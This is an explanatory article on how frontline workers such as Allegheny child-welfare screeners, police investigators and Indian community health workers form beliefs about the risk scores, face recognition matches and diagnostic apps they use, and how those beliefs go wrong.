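# How frontline workers form beliefs about the AI tools they must rely on

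## Background: the workers, their tools and the words used here

Frontline workers are people who deal directly with the public or with patients and decide individual cases, such as police officers, nurses, doctors, child-protection screeners and benefits caseworkers. Many of them now use decision-support tools, which are software that gives a score, alert, match, recommendation or draft for a person to check before acting. Their employers usually chose the tool. Researchers in computing, medicine and public administration study what workers believe these tools can do, where those beliefs come from, how accurate they are, and how far they explain what workers do with the output.

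In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, for example, call screeners at the child-welfare hotline take reports from people worried about a child. The county must investigate some kinds of allegation, but for others, including neglect, truancy and substance use by parents, screeners can decide whether to open an investigation, according to Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024). Screeners know what the caller said and can also look through hundreds of items in public records about the family, such as earlier child-welfare cases and criminal history. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), a study of the hotline, notes that this is too much information to use systematically on every call. Since August 2016, the county has therefore given screeners a score from 1 to 20, which software calculates from the records. Screeners must then judge how much weight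 a given score deserves.

The answer depends partly on what the number predicts, and descriptions differ. Allegheny County's public account of the system, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the number as an estimate of how likely a child is to experience harm within two years. *AI Failure Loops in Devalued Work*, by Kawakami, Taylor and colleagues (2025), gives a narrower description, in which the model predicts whether the authorities will remove the child from home within two years, an imperfect proxy for maltreatment. A child can suffer harm and stay at home, so a screener who has read only the county's description will have a slightly wrong idea of what 17 means.

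*Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment with a related tool elsewhere, cites an internal county report from 2019 that gave Allegheny's model an AUC ("area under the curve"), a measure of how well it predicts, of 0.72. This means that if we pick at random one child whom the authorities later removed from home and one whom they did not, the model gives the removed child the higher score about 72 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. The score is therefore informative but still gets many comparisons wrong. A screener could work at the hotline for years without coming across that figure.

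### Street-level discretion

The American political scientist Michael Lipsky gave workers like this screener their academic name, street-level bureaucrats, in a 1980 book. He meant the staff of schools, police and welfare departments, lower courts and legal services offices, who deal directly with citizens and have considerable freedom in how they do their jobs. Lipsky argued that these workers make much of public policy in practice through their daily encounters. Their freedom is hard to remove because laws can't cover every case in advance. A statute can require a county to protect children from neglect, but legislators can't list every household that qualifies, so somebody has to judge each case.

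How much room a decision-support tool leaves for that judgement depends a good deal on the worker's standing. Kawakami and colleagues compare occupations on this point. Judges in some American courts receive scores from COMPAS, a tool that estimates the risk of reoffending, and can ignore them without fear for their jobs. Doctors ignored many early decision-support tools, some of which had cost millions of dollars, and developers responded by consulting doctors more. Hotline screeners, by contrast, must use the Allegheny tool.

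### What the tools produce

The Allegheny number is a *risk score*, meaning that it places a case on a scale and the worker decides what to do.

An *alert* is a signal that the worker should look at something now. In live facial recognition, police mount cameras in a public place and software compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist of wanted people. If a face is similar enough to one on the list, the system alerts nearby officers, who decide whether to approach the person. Some hospital software similarly alerts staff to patients whose condition may be about to worsen.

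A *match* pairs one record with another, usually at a worker's request. A British investigator with a picture of a suspect from a street camera or a phone can run it against the Police National Database, which holds more than 16.5 million facial records. The system lists the most similar images, and an operator verifies a match before passing it on, according to a 2026 briefing from POST, the UK Parliament's office for science and technology. The system gives each pair of images a similarity score, which is its measure of how alike they are. Live systems also use such scores. Some police forces set the threshold at 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the software discards anything lower. A score of 0.6 does not mean a 60% chance that the two images show the same person, though an officer might easily read it that way.

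A *recommendation* names an action to take. Some hospital tools, for example, recommend treatments. In its early years, the Allegheny tool labelled the referrals it rated most serious "auto screen-in", which made investigation the default. Staff could still decide otherwise (Allegheny County, *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, 2019).

*Generated text* is a draft that the worker reads, corrects and signs. Draft One, made by the body-camera company Axon, writes a first version of a police report from the camera's audio, according to *AI in Law Enforcement* (2025), a brief from PORAC, a Californian police officers' association. British social workers use transcription tools that turn a recorded conversation into case notes. Errors in generated text appear as fluent sentences. CARE (2026), a British charity, describes official records that contained mistaken warnings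 of suicidal thoughts, which a later reader would have had no obvious reason to doubt.

### Who chooses a tool, and who answers for it

Allegheny's Department of Human Services invited proposals in 2014 and gave the contract to a group of academics led from Auckland University of Technology. Kawakami and colleagues report that the tool's creators asked screeners for their views only after building the model, through narrow surveys that mainly checked whether staff had understood a short training session.

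Police forces mostly buy their AI tools from outside companies. *Mapping the Probabilistic AI Ecosystem in Criminal Justice in England and Wales* (Taka, Sevegnani and colleagues, 2025) identified 58 AI tools, of which outside companies had developed 57%, the police or other justice bodies 22%, and collaborations with universities 9%. Individual forces often introduce these tools on their own. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*, the United States has more than 18,000 law enforcement agencies, each of which makes its own decision, and most police departments have nobody on staff with the expertise to check a vendor's claims about AI-written reports.

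The people who set up the tool then make choices that look technical but change what the worker sees. For example, raising a face recognition threshold reduces wrong alerts but lets more wanted people pass unnoticed. Someone also decides who goes on the watchlist, or which risk scores trigger a default. The officer beside the camera has rarely made any of these choices and may not know that anyone did.

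Responsibility for AI tools tends to fall on the workers who use them. *Social workers fully accountable for use of AI tools* (Information for Practice, 2026) describes a study by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, which found that social workers were fully accountable for their use of AI tools despite a lack of training and guidance. In policing, responsibility is often unclear. The National Policing Institute's *The AI Adoption Strategy Gap in Policing* (2026) argues that an agency can declare that a human remains "in the loop" without working out where in the process the check happens or who is responsible for a wrong output. When Indiana replaced caseworker interviews with online forms and a call centre, denials of benefits applications rose by 50%. The Roosevelt Institute, an American think tank, recounts that the remaining state employees had to correct the mistakes,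 and that many burned out and left.

### How widely workers use these tools

Figures on AI use need careful interpretation because "uses AI" can mean working with a score that influences a child-protection decision or with a program that tidies up an email.

In policing, face recognition is the best-documented case. Thirteen of the 43 forces in England and Wales used live facial recognition in March 2026, with a national rollout planned, and police ran 252,798 retrospective searches during 2024, according to POST. Of the 58 policing tools that Taka and colleagues mapped, a third were in regular deployment and 38% had reached the trial stage, but the map is incomplete because some forces declined to talk. American figures are less reliable. At a National Policing Institute roundtable in April 2026, 83% of the agencies present had formally deployed at least one AI tool, but only 13 agencies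 attended, all by invitation, and Microsoft hosted the event. PowerDMS's *AI in Public Safety*, a broader survey that counted individuals rather than agencies, found that 22.8% of 1,975 public safety staff had used AI to support operations. The survey lists report writing first among the uses. PowerDMS sells software to these agencies, so it has an interest in the subject.

Health care is further along. The American Medical Association's *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* reports that 81% of American physicians in its annual survey used AI in their practices in early 2026, up from 38% in 2023. The most common uses are documenting care and summarising research, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Physicians' use of AI doubled from 2023 to 2026*. Hospital figures are a better guide to tools that bear on decisions about patients. In a 2024 survey of American hospitals,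 31.5% had generative AI built into the electronic health record and another 24.7% planned to add it within a year, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*. In the same survey, 71% reported having predictive AI, most often to forecast how sick inpatients would become, and four in five of those hospitals got at least some of it from their record system's supplier.

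Risk scores remain rare in American child protection, despite the attention Allegheny has drawn. Representatives of 21 state and local agencies attended a federal meeting on predictive models in December 2025, and StateScoop reported that only four of the states represented had counties that used them. The federal Administration for Children and Families says most agencies still assess risk with manual questionnaires, which it considers slow and poor at prediction, and it wants states to change. The agency's parent department is offering $6 million for pilots, according to Route Fifty's *HHS wants states to use more predictive analytics in child welfare* (2026). Generated text has spread faster in British social care, where the Ada Lovelace Institute counts 85 local authorities using AI transcription. In the ten-country survey reported in *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?*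 (Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues, 2026), however, social welfare and housing staff were the least likely of any profession to use AI.

### False alarms, misses and base rates

A tool that flags something can make two kinds of error. A *false alarm* is when the tool flags something that is not there, and a *miss* is when it fails to flag something that is. How often a worker encounters either error depends on the tool and on the *base rate*, which is how common the thing is among all the cases the tool examines.

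In 2024–25, the Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition in London produced 2,077 alerts, ten of which were false. The force gives its false alert rate as 0.0003%, which is the number of false alerts divided by the number of faces scanned. The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* puts the number of scanned faces at more than three million. An officer who has just received an alert needs to know the share of alerts that are wrong. That share is about 0.5%, which is still low but more than a thousand times the published rate.

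It is low partly because many wanted people passed the cameras, producing roughly one true alert for every 1,500 faces. If the system scanned another three million faces, including only ten people on the watchlist, and found all ten, it would also wrongly flag about ten other people at the same false alert rate. Half of the alerts would then be false, with no change in the software, and an officer who had learned to trust alerts in the first setting would trust them far too much in the second. Reliability can also vary with the person in front of the camera. POST cites 2025 tests of a common retrospective system that showed more false positives for Black and Asian faces.

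Misses appear nowhere in the Metropolitan Police figures. When a wanted person walks past and no alert sounds, the officers have nothing to notice.

### Belief, trust, reliance and override

A *belief* about a tool is something a worker takes to be true of it, and it can be false. For example, a screener might believe that a score of 20 from the Allegheny model means a child is in danger tonight. That would be wrong, because the model predicts removal over two years. The mistake would matter because the law and their training direct screeners to assess immediate risk.

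*Trust* is the attitude of expecting the tool to do its job in a situation where it might not. *Calibrated trust* is trust that matches the tool's real reliability. *Reliance* is the behaviour of acting on the output, whether or not the worker trusts it. An *override* is a decision against an output the worker has seen, so a nurse who never opened the alert has not overridden it. In Allegheny between December 2016 and November 2018, staff agreed with 61% of the "auto screen-in" labels and overrode the other 39%.

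That 61% may be a poor measure of trust. The screeners whose accounts Kawakami and colleagues draw on knew that the agency expected them not to disagree with the tool "too often". They feared for their jobs if they did, and often went along with a score against their own best judgement. Some saved their disagreements for the families for whom it mattered most. A screener who opens an investigation because of a score she thinks is wrong is relying on a tool she distrusts, and the county's statistics don't distinguish her decision from that of a screener who trusts it. A screener can also fully trust a low score and be unable to act on it, because the county must investigate some allegations whatever the score.

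## What a belief about a tool contains

A hotline screener in Allegheny County often has an explanation for why a family scored 19, such as the number of earlier reports about the family or the father's criminal record. She may use the same explanation to guess the next family's score before the software displays it. The beliefs she uses to explain and predict what the tool will do make up her *mental model* of it. *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022), an interview study of the hotline's staff, adds that people build up such beliefs through experience and then act on them.

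A mental model can be useful without being complete or technical. Most drivers can't explain how their brakes work, but they know that stopping takes longer on ice.

A worker's attitude to AI in general, meaning how hopeful or worried she feels about the technology, reveals little about her knowledge of the tool she uses. One Allegheny screener told interviewers "I hate it" and thought the score should have no role. The same screener gave one of the more careful accounts of how the score behaves, pointing out that a long family history does not always produce a high number and that other factors probably matter too.

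A *folk theory* is an informal explanation of how a system works that circulates in a group. One folk theory at the Allegheny hotline is "The more people on the report, the higher the score." A screener who accepts it makes it part of her own mental model, but she can also hear it every week and doubt it. *AI literacy* is general knowledge of how AI systems work and the skill to judge them, such as knowing that a model learns patterns from past records and can repeat their faults. It helps a worker ask good questions about a tool, but the answers depend on the specific tool and workplace. A general course would not teach a screener that her county removed welfare records from its model in November 2018.

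### The parts of a mental model

The separate beliefs in a mental model are easier to check for accuracy than the model as a whole. They concern which data the tool uses, what it predicts, what its output means, how often it errs and in which kinds of case. On data, an Allegheny screener might believe that the score takes account of a father who lives elsewhere. On what the tool predicts, she might believe that it forecasts removal from home rather than injury. She might also take a score of 14 to mean twice the risk of a 7, which is a belief about the output's meaning that a scale from 1 to 20 doesn't guarantee. She will also have some idea, perhaps never put into words, of how often scores are badly off and which families this tends to happen to.

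A worker can be right about some of these things and wrong about others, and the mistakes have different consequences. A screener who wrongly thinks that the score counts welfare benefits may discount the scores of poor families to correct for a factor the tool does not use. One who misreads the scale will give the score the wrong weight in every case. One who knows the overall error rate but not which kinds of cases have the most errors may trust the tool about the right amount on average and still follow it where it is least accurate.

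### The Allegheny interviews

Kawakami and colleagues visited the hotline's office twice within two weeks and spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors. They sat beside the screeners through 32 calls, seven of which led to a recommendation made with the tool, and watched two supervisors make 14 decisions in an hour and a half. Staff thought aloud as they worked. The interviews afterward lasted 47 minutes on average. The researchers then compared what staff said with the published description of the model.

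In the observed procedure, a screener took a call, ran the tool and recommended whether to investigate, and a supervisor made the final decision. A score of 18 or more on the tool's scale from 1 to 20 made investigation mandatory unless the supervisor went through an override procedure.

A study of 13 people in one office can show that a belief exists and how someone came to hold it, but not how common it is among child-protection staff. The researchers added their questions about how staff learn about the tool only after the first visit, so three of the nine screeners never answered them. Still, eight of the 13 participants had spent at least five years in their jobs, and the tool was then about five years old.

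Most of the screeners knew very little about how the tool worked, and one asked the interviewer whether she knew. They remembered being trained years earlier to run the tool and view the score, but few could recall anyone with authority telling them which facts about a family it used or how much each one counted. The screen displayed only a number or a message about mandatory screening.

This ignorance was deliberate policy, because the tool's designers and administrators worried that staff who understood the model would game it. A screener chooses the category of the allegation and enters the people involved, so if she knew what raised the score, she could adjust those entries until she got the score she wanted. Meanwhile, the county published documentation of the model online, so a member of the public could find out more about the tool than screeners had learned in training.

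The designers had reason to worry about gaming, but withholding information from workers did not remove the opportunity. One participant had correctly inferred, without official help, that the type of allegation affected the score. She or he described not wanting "to go super crazy on allegations" when entering them, in case this raised the score unfairly, which is a mild version of what the designers feared. Kawakami and colleagues doubt whether the secrecy achieved its aim, and found that it left staff distrustful of the tool and feeling poorly equipped to use it.

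### Guessing games and reruns

Screeners filled the gap by experimenting. Before running the tool, they would look through a family's history and, as one put it, "gamble on what this score's gonna be." The office was open and crowded, and people overheard each other's cases. Officially, each case belonged to one screener and one supervisor, but a supervisor puzzled by a score of 19 on a report that looked minor would talk it over with whoever was nearby.

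Some staff ran the tool twice on the same case, first without a family member and then with that person included, and compared the scores. They could not change much else without spoiling the county's documentation, because the tool takes its data from saved records.

This comparison is better than guessing because it isolates the effect of one person, but it doesn't isolate the effect of any single fact about that person. Adding a father increases the number of parents on the report and also brings in whatever the records contain about him. One screener described a mother with no history at the agency whose report became a mandatory investigation once it included the father. The screener thought this was because he had children with other people who had a long history there. That may be right, but the comparison shows only that including the father made the difference.

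Both methods also test a belief only against the tool's score. A screener can become very good at predicting the score without learning whether it was a good guide to what happened to the child.

### The screeners' beliefs compared with the model

The model gives each factor a weight. A positive weight raises the score and a negative weight lowers it, if everything else about the case stays the same. The table compares five common beliefs with the weights and inputs that Kawakami and colleagues took from the model's documentation.

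| Factor | What workers believed | What the model did | Was the belief right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-referrals | Repeated reports about a family push the score up | Gave past referrals a positive weight | Yes, though some expected the effect every time |
| Number of children | More people on a report, of any kind, mean a higher score | Gave the number of children a negative weight, but parents, alleged perpetrators and victims positive ones | Wrong for children, right for the others |
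| Welfare records | Receiving public assistance raises the score | Had not used these records since November 2018 | Out of date |
| Type of allegation | Some thought it had little or no effect, while others knew that it counted | Had used broad categories of allegation since 2018 | Divided |
| Age of the child | Younger alleged victims score higher | Gave infants, toddlers and preschool children more weight than teenagers | Largely yes |

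The staff did respectably for people working without a manual, mostly identifying factors that the model used. Their mistakes were to generalise too far, get the direction of an effect wrong, or miss a change that nobody had explained to them. How well they judged the size of each effect is unknown.

The mistake about children is understandable. A negative weight means that an extra child lowers the score when all else is equal, but families seldom differ only in their number of children. A large family may well have more adults on file and more past reports, both of which raise the score. A screener who noticed that big families tend to score high could therefore have seen a real pattern and still been wrong about its cause. Her belief would help her predict the next score, but it would be a poor guide to whether a particular family had been scored unfairly.

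Something similar is true of the belief that any contact with public services raises the score. The model gave a small positive weight to records of substance abuse but a small negative weight to records of neurotic disorders. One screener attributed a high score to the father's criminal record and the mother's drug use. The criminal-history features the study describes concern whether the alleged victim is on juvenile probation, so it is unclear whether the father's record raised the score.

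These beliefs affected decisions. Workers often justified disagreeing with a score by naming the factor they thought had inflated it. One supervisor objected that public assistance and old crimes drove the number, and that neither showed that a child was in danger. The objection to old crimes may have had some basis, but the one about assistance was about a version of the model the county had already replaced. Another screener was sure that allegations did not affect the score until, with a researcher watching, a rerun that included new allegations of neglect and substance abuse produced a higher one.

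Screeners understood what the tool predicts better than one might expect after so little training. Several knew that the score concerned removal within two years, although a supervisor worried that screeners would read it as a measure of immediate danger. One of them had noticed that, because only the agency can remove a child, its own involvement with a family raises the chance of the outcome the tool forecasts. Others understood the two-year horizon but thought it was the wrong basis for their decisions. In 2018, a deputy director of the department had described getting screeners to trust the score as "a process", but a worker who thinks the tool predicts the wrong thing may have no false belief for training to correct.

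Staff had more trouble understanding what the scores meant, particularly in the middle of the scale. They had a rule for scores of 18 and above and a rough sense that low scores meant low risk. Supervisors complained about scores between about 10 and 14, which they called "yellow reports". Staff could make little sense of these scores and generally disregarded them.

They knew best which kinds of case were likely to produce a misleading score. Parents in a custody dispute sometimes report each other repeatedly, which raises the score whether or not the child is at risk. In one case, staff overrode a high score because the inputs included a father whom the screener knew to be in jail and out of contact with the child. In another, they opened an investigation despite a low score because it took no account of a worrying relative who was visiting. The screeners could recognise these scores as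 misleading without understanding the model's weights, because they had learned an important fact on the telephone that was missing from the data. This may explain why staff could often recognise a mistaken score, as earlier statistical work on the hotline had suggested.

The staff had only impressions of how often the tool erred overall, and a single strange episode could shape those impressions. One supervisor ran the tool several times on the same case, with no apparent change to the inputs, and saw the score drop from 14 (moderate risk) to 7 (low risk). Kawakami and colleagues do not identify the cause. Episodes like this persuaded some staff that the tool was unreliable. Their conclusion is understandable, but one unstable score is weak evidence of how well thousands of others predict removal, and the staff had no error rate to compare it with. A screener compared using the tool without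 knowing its data to "religious faith".

Staff could try to correct such impressions through the software's field for questions and comments, but they seldom got an answer they found useful. Some replies explained why the score had been right, and several workers stopped writing.

### Beliefs about the employer

How workers act also depends on beliefs unrelated to the software. Allegheny staff had attended or heard about monthly meetings where an analytics team discussed how often staff overrode mandatory investigations. Nobody had told them what rate was acceptable, but they inferred that there was a limit and that they had exceeded it in some months.

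Screeners' beliefs about what the agency required could outweigh everything they thought about the tool. One screener told the researchers that the score had never changed a recommendation of hers, but they then watched her switch from closing a case to recommending investigation after seeing a high score. "I have to recommend it," she explained, although the score was below the level that made investigation mandatory. She decided based on a mistaken belief about what the agency required, so even a perfect mental model of the tool would not have predicted her decision.

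Allegheny County has kept using the tool since the interviews and published an evaluation of its impact in 2024, so the table above describes only one version of it. Beliefs about data are especially likely to become outdated, because a county can change its model without changing what workers see on the screen.

### The "93% match"

An Allegheny screener sees scores all day and can revise her ideas about them, but a police investigator may see a tool's output only once in a case, as a phrase in a colleague's email. A face recognition result reached the investigator this way in the case of Robert Dillon, a commercial crabber from Fort Myers, Florida. Dillon is suing over his arrest, and this account comes largely from his *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed by lawyers from the American Civil Liberties Union and others, which gives only his side.

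Late on 2 November 2023, a man at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach repeatedly asked a girl under twelve to leave with him. An officer obtained pictures of the man from the restaurant's surveillance footage. Dillon's lawyers believe that the officer photographed a computer screen with his phone, and that a sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office then ran those photographs through a face recognition program. The face in the photographs was partly in shadow and turned from the camera. On 15 December the sergeant emailed the investigator. As quoted in the complaint, the investigator's notes record "a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon, and the application for an arrest warrant used the same words.

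When facial recognition software reports a "93% match", the 93 is a similarity score, like the 0.6 that some British police forces use as a threshold. Most people who read it will wrongly suppose that the police were 93% sure, or that the program would be wrong seven times in a hundred. The software calculates the score by converting each face into a *template*, a set of numbers that represents its features, and measuring how close two templates are. Some systems express the score as a percentage, some as a number up to 1,000 and others on different scales, so the percent sign is the designer's choice.

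A similarity score cannot be the probability that two pictures show the same man. Suppose the police compare a picture of a suspect with a photograph of Dillon and get 93. The score would be the same whether Dillon's photograph was one of a thousand in the database or one of 38 million, and whether or not the real culprit's photograph was there too. But the probability that Dillon is the culprit would be very different in those situations. If the culprit's face is not in the database, every candidate the search returns is the wrong person, however high the scores.

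### Why a large database yields look-alikes

The size of the database matters because each search makes so many comparisons. The *false match rate* is the share of comparisons between two different people that nevertheless reach the score the police treat as a match. Multiplying it by the number of photographs gives the number of look-alikes to expect from a search:

look-alikes expected = photographs in the database × false match rate

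FACES, a Florida system run by the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, held more than 38.5 million images in 2022, including driver's licence photographs and mugshots. The ACLU of Florida's original *Complaint* (2026) alleged that the sergeant had searched FACES, but the amended complaint refers only to "an FRT [facial recognition technology] database". FACES is only an example of database size here, and the false match rates are invented for illustration.

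If the software wrongly matches one pair of strangers in a million, a search of the 38.5 million photos in FACES should produce 38.5 look-alikes. At one in 100,000 it should produce 385, and even at one in ten million it should produce about four. A search of 1,000 local mugshots at the one-in-a-million rate should produce only 0.001 look-alikes, or one for every thousand searches. An investigator used to a small collection could come to believe the software is almost infallible and then be badly misled when using it on a statewide one.

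Now suppose the culprit's photograph is in the large database and the software finds it. At one false match in a million, the search returns the culprit and 38 or 39 other people, and any of them might have a score of 93. Before the police know anything else, a candidate picked at random from this group has about a one in 40 chance, or 2.5%, of being the culprit.

In real searches, some people have several photographs in the database, so 38 false matches may mean fewer than 38 individuals. With a clear picture, the true match also tends to score higher than the look-alikes, so the top candidate has a better than one in 40 chance of being correct. A dark, angled photograph of a screen weakens that advantage. The investigator needed to know how many other candidates there were and how they had scored. Dillon's lawyers allege that the sergeant did not tell him and that nothing indicates he asked.

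Investigators normally use other evidence to tell a culprit from people who resemble him. According to the ACLU, the restaurant's manager had called the man a regular customer, while Dillon lived more than 300 miles away. A search of licence plate readers found neither of Dillon's vehicles in the county around the date of the incident. When the investigator telephoned, Dillon denied everything, said he had never been to the town and described a scar running from his hairline to his nose. The complaint alleges that the warrant application left all of this out.

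The application did include a photo line-up. The manager had looked at six photographs, picked Dillon's and written that she was "100%" sure. She had been busy that night and had not seen everything that happened between the man and the girl, but she believed she knew him by sight. The line-up was not an independent check on the software, because the software had selected Dillon for his resemblance to the culprit. The police normally choose the other photographs in a line-up to resemble the suspect, in this case Dillon, so he was likely to look more like the culprit than any of them did. A witness with an accurate memory could easily pick him because of the same resemblance. Believing that the two results are separate evidence is a second mistake about what the output means, and probably a harder one to notice than misreading a percentage.

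It is difficult to say who held these beliefs. Dillon recalls the investigator telling him that he was "convinced", but the documents show only that a misleading phrase passed from an email into police notes and then to a judge. Jacksonville Beach's written policy on FACES correctly described its results as "strictly investigative leads", but it did not explain what a similarity score was, warn about look-alikes or define independent confirmation. An officer could believe he was following the policy by holding a line-up. Senior officials knew the technology's limits. Jacksonville's sheriff has said that he would throw out of his office anyone who offered a face recognition hit as grounds for arrest, and the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office stated after Dillon sued that such results are "never 'matches'". The misleading wording may have been more than one sergeant's slip, since the ACLU of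 Florida alleges that the Jacksonville sheriff's office called a result in another wrongful arrest an "85% match".

A deputy arrested Dillon at home on 26 August 2024, and he spent the night in custody. Prosecutors dropped all charges on 24 October. The ACLU's *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach* (2026) explains that he sued on 10 June 2026, seeking money and changes in policy. The amended complaint of 13 July no longer names the Pinellas sheriff. The remaining defendants are the city, the investigator, the sergeant and the sheriff of Jacksonville. The city told reporters that it does not comment on pending litigation, according to News From The States. Its police department had earlier said that the state attorney's office decides whether to issue a warrant. When Dillon's lawyers amended the complaint, the case was pending in federal court, and the claims about what the officers knew and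 left out were still allegations.

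## Stories from the news, films and colleagues

The investigator in Jacksonville Beach heard about the face recognition result from a sergeant. His understanding of "93%" was probably a *secondhand belief*, a belief about a tool that a worker gets from what other people say, write or show rather than from using it. Allegheny's screeners, who guessed scores before running the tool, could check what colleagues told them against the next score. A worker who seldom sees a tool's output, or whose employer has only just bought the tool, must rely mostly on stories.

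Some stories are about AI in general, such as a television report about a self-driving car crash. A nurse who watches it learns that computer failures can hurt people, but she learns nothing about the software that warns her when a patient is getting worse, because that software uses different data for a different task.

Other stories are about the same tool, or a very similar one, used elsewhere. An officer whose force is about to introduce face recognition might read about Robert Dillon's arrest and learn that the same mistake could happen in his own force. He wouldn't learn how likely it is, because his force may use different software and settings.

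A colleague's story about the tool in their shared office involves the same software, settings and sort of cases that the listener works with. The Allegheny supervisor who watched a score drop from 14 to 7 had a story like this. But people repeat what is strange, and nobody at the hotline would have been interested in hearing about a family that looked like a 6 and scored 6.

Stories of every sort usually leave out the total number of cases. If newspapers had covered each of the Metropolitan Police's ten false alerts, an officer who read all ten articles would still not know whether they were out of a hundred alerts or a million.

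### News and film

For *Exploring and Understanding Law Enforcement's Relationship with Technology* (2023), Dempsey, Brunet and Dubljević interviewed 20 police officers in North Carolina between November 2021 and March 2022. Five officers needed the interviewer to explain what AI meant. Ten viewed AI favourably, two unfavourably, and eight were undecided. They were less keen on self-driving cars, with six in favour, seven against and seven undecided.

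One of the undecided officers approved of the driver aids already on sale, such as brakes that stop a car from reversing into somebody, but thought full self-driving needed more time. The officer had recently seen a television report about a car that crashed while driving itself, and said, "I think it was a Tesla."

The caution may have been sensible, but one crash is a weak reason for it. Judging whether self-driving cars are ready requires knowing how often they and human drivers crash over a given distance. A colleague in the same study, an officer who had attended many accidents, blamed driver error for the overwhelming majority and hoped that automation would make the roads safer. This officer had direct experience, but only of human drivers, which is half of the comparison.

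Another officer hated the idea and imagined a hacker taking over a Tesla and crashing it. The published excerpt gives no source for this scenario, which might have come from a film, a news item or the officer's own imagination. Research on film constantly runs into this problem. Many people's ideas of AI seem to come from films, but interviewers can't know unless they ask, and most people would struggle to answer. The officers' quoted remarks about AI and self-driving cars mention television but no film.

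The officers also disagreed about ShotSpotter, a gunfire detection system that some American police forces actually use. Three said it improved response times and saved lives. Three others objected that such technology had no effect on crime, cost too much for their departments or did not work in rural areas. An officer whose department can't afford a system has presumably heard about its effects from somebody else, but Dempsey and colleagues do not trace these opinions to their sources.

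The sample leaned towards senior staff. The researchers found their first participants through leadership and management courses at North Carolina State University, who then recruited others. Seventeen of the 20 participants had at least ten years' service and 11 supervised other people, so the interviews are weak evidence of what new patrol officers think.

### Health workers who had heard little about AI

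Community health workers in the northern Indian state of Uttar Pradesh have a few weeks of medical training and visit families at home. In *Examining Perceptions of Explainable AI with Community Health Workers in Rural India*, Okolo, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) showed 35 of them an app that appeared to diagnose jaundice in newborn babies from a photograph. The demonstration used a doll and prepared results, with no working model. Most of the women had never heard of AI. Only a few guessed that the app looked at skin colour, and some compared what it did to magic.

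The health workers made up for what they didn't know about the app by comparing it to machines they already knew. One said that the app checked for jaundice in the same way as a thermometer checks for fever. A health worker acts on a thermometer's reading without being shown how it was produced. Many of the women trusted the app in the same way, and one said that "a machine can never be wrong." When the app's explanations conflicted with what they knew about jaundice, they tended to doubt their own knowledge.

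The comparison with a thermometer is misleading because a thermometer responds directly to heat. An app that uses a photograph has to infer illness from how the baby looks, and poor light can make a baby look different in the photograph when its health is the same.

In 2020, researchers sent 21 health workers in the same state a short video about a similar imaginary app, for pneumonia. The narration mentioned that the app sometimes made mistakes. Seventeen of the women still said they would trust it to be correct, and six would have accepted its diagnosis over their own. In a review of this line of research, Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2026) warn that such workers often treat AI output as infallible and may rely on it too much.

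The women's faith had limits, though. A few mentioned that the thermometers they used for Covid screening sometimes malfunctioned. Fifteen of the 21 thought their training would let them recognise a wrong diagnosis, and some planned to rerun the app until it gave the right one. None of the women had used either app on a real patient, so it is hard to know how any of this would work with a sick child.

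These women seem to have got the idea of an infallible machine mainly from ordinary equipment that usually works. They had encountered very little of the hype that people often blame for excessive trust in AI. A believable story about the app's failures might have helped correct their belief, but one sentence in a video was evidently not enough.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

A national scandal is closer to an experiment for researchers, because a whole profession hears the same story at about the same time. The Dutch tax authorities used an algorithm to select risky-looking applications for childcare benefits, partly on the basis of nationality, and staff then checked those applications by hand. The authorities wrongly accused families, most of them with dual nationality, of fraud and demanded repayments, sometimes of tens of thousands of euros. A parliamentary committee published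 its report, "Unprecedented Injustice", in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month.

*Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports three experiments on how people use algorithmic advice. When the scandal peaked, the researchers had already run the first two, with 605 and 904 members of the public, and were preparing the third, with 1,345 civil servants.

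In all three experiments, participants played members of a school board who could keep only two of three new teachers. For each teacher, they saw a personnel officer's written evaluation and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted her future performance. The researchers made the two sources conflict by never giving the worst written evaluation to the teacher with the lowest score, a 4. About half the participants read that an algorithm had produced the scores, and the rest read that consultants had. Everyone read that the scores were 95% accurate.

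The researchers first looked for automation bias, which is following a tool's wrong output or missing something because the tool did not flag it. In this task, people showing that bias would follow the algorithm more often than they followed the consultants, despite the written evaluation.

They were also looking for *selective adherence*, which means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype of the person concerned. In the second and third experiments, the teacher with the lowest score had either a typical Dutch surname, such as Jansen, or the name El Amrani, which is common among Dutch people of Moroccan descent. A participant who would dismiss El Amrani for scoring 4, but ignore the same score for Jansen, adheres selectively. Research that Alon-Barkat and Busuioc cite found signs of this in real decisions. Judges in Kentucky were more likely to accept a low risk score for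 a white defendant and to override a similar score for a black one.

The table shows the share of participants who followed the score by dismissing the lowest-scoring teacher. The rows on surnames cover only participants of Dutch descent.

| Condition | Public, February 2020 | Public, March 2020 | Civil servants, February 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from an algorithm | 11.5% | 10.8% | 4.8% |
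| Score from consultants | 11.9% | 9.5% | 8.6% |
| Lowest-scoring teacher has a Dutch surname | Not tested | 8.6% | 8.3% |
| Lowest-scoring teacher has a Moroccan surname | Not tested | 12.3% | 5.0% |

Most people in every group followed the written evaluation, regardless of the score's source. The public followed algorithms and consultants about equally often, so the first two experiments showed no sign of automation bias.

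The second experiment did find selective adherence, but the evidence is fairly weak. The difference between 8.6% and 12.3% is statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which looks for an effect in one direction chosen beforehand. Most of the difference came from participants who believed that consultants had written the scores. In that group, 12.9% dismissed the teacher with the Moroccan surname and 6.2% the one with the Dutch surname. Among those who believed the scores came from an algorithm, the figures were 11.6% and 10.6%. This contrast could be chance, but there is no indication that an algorithm made the bias worse.

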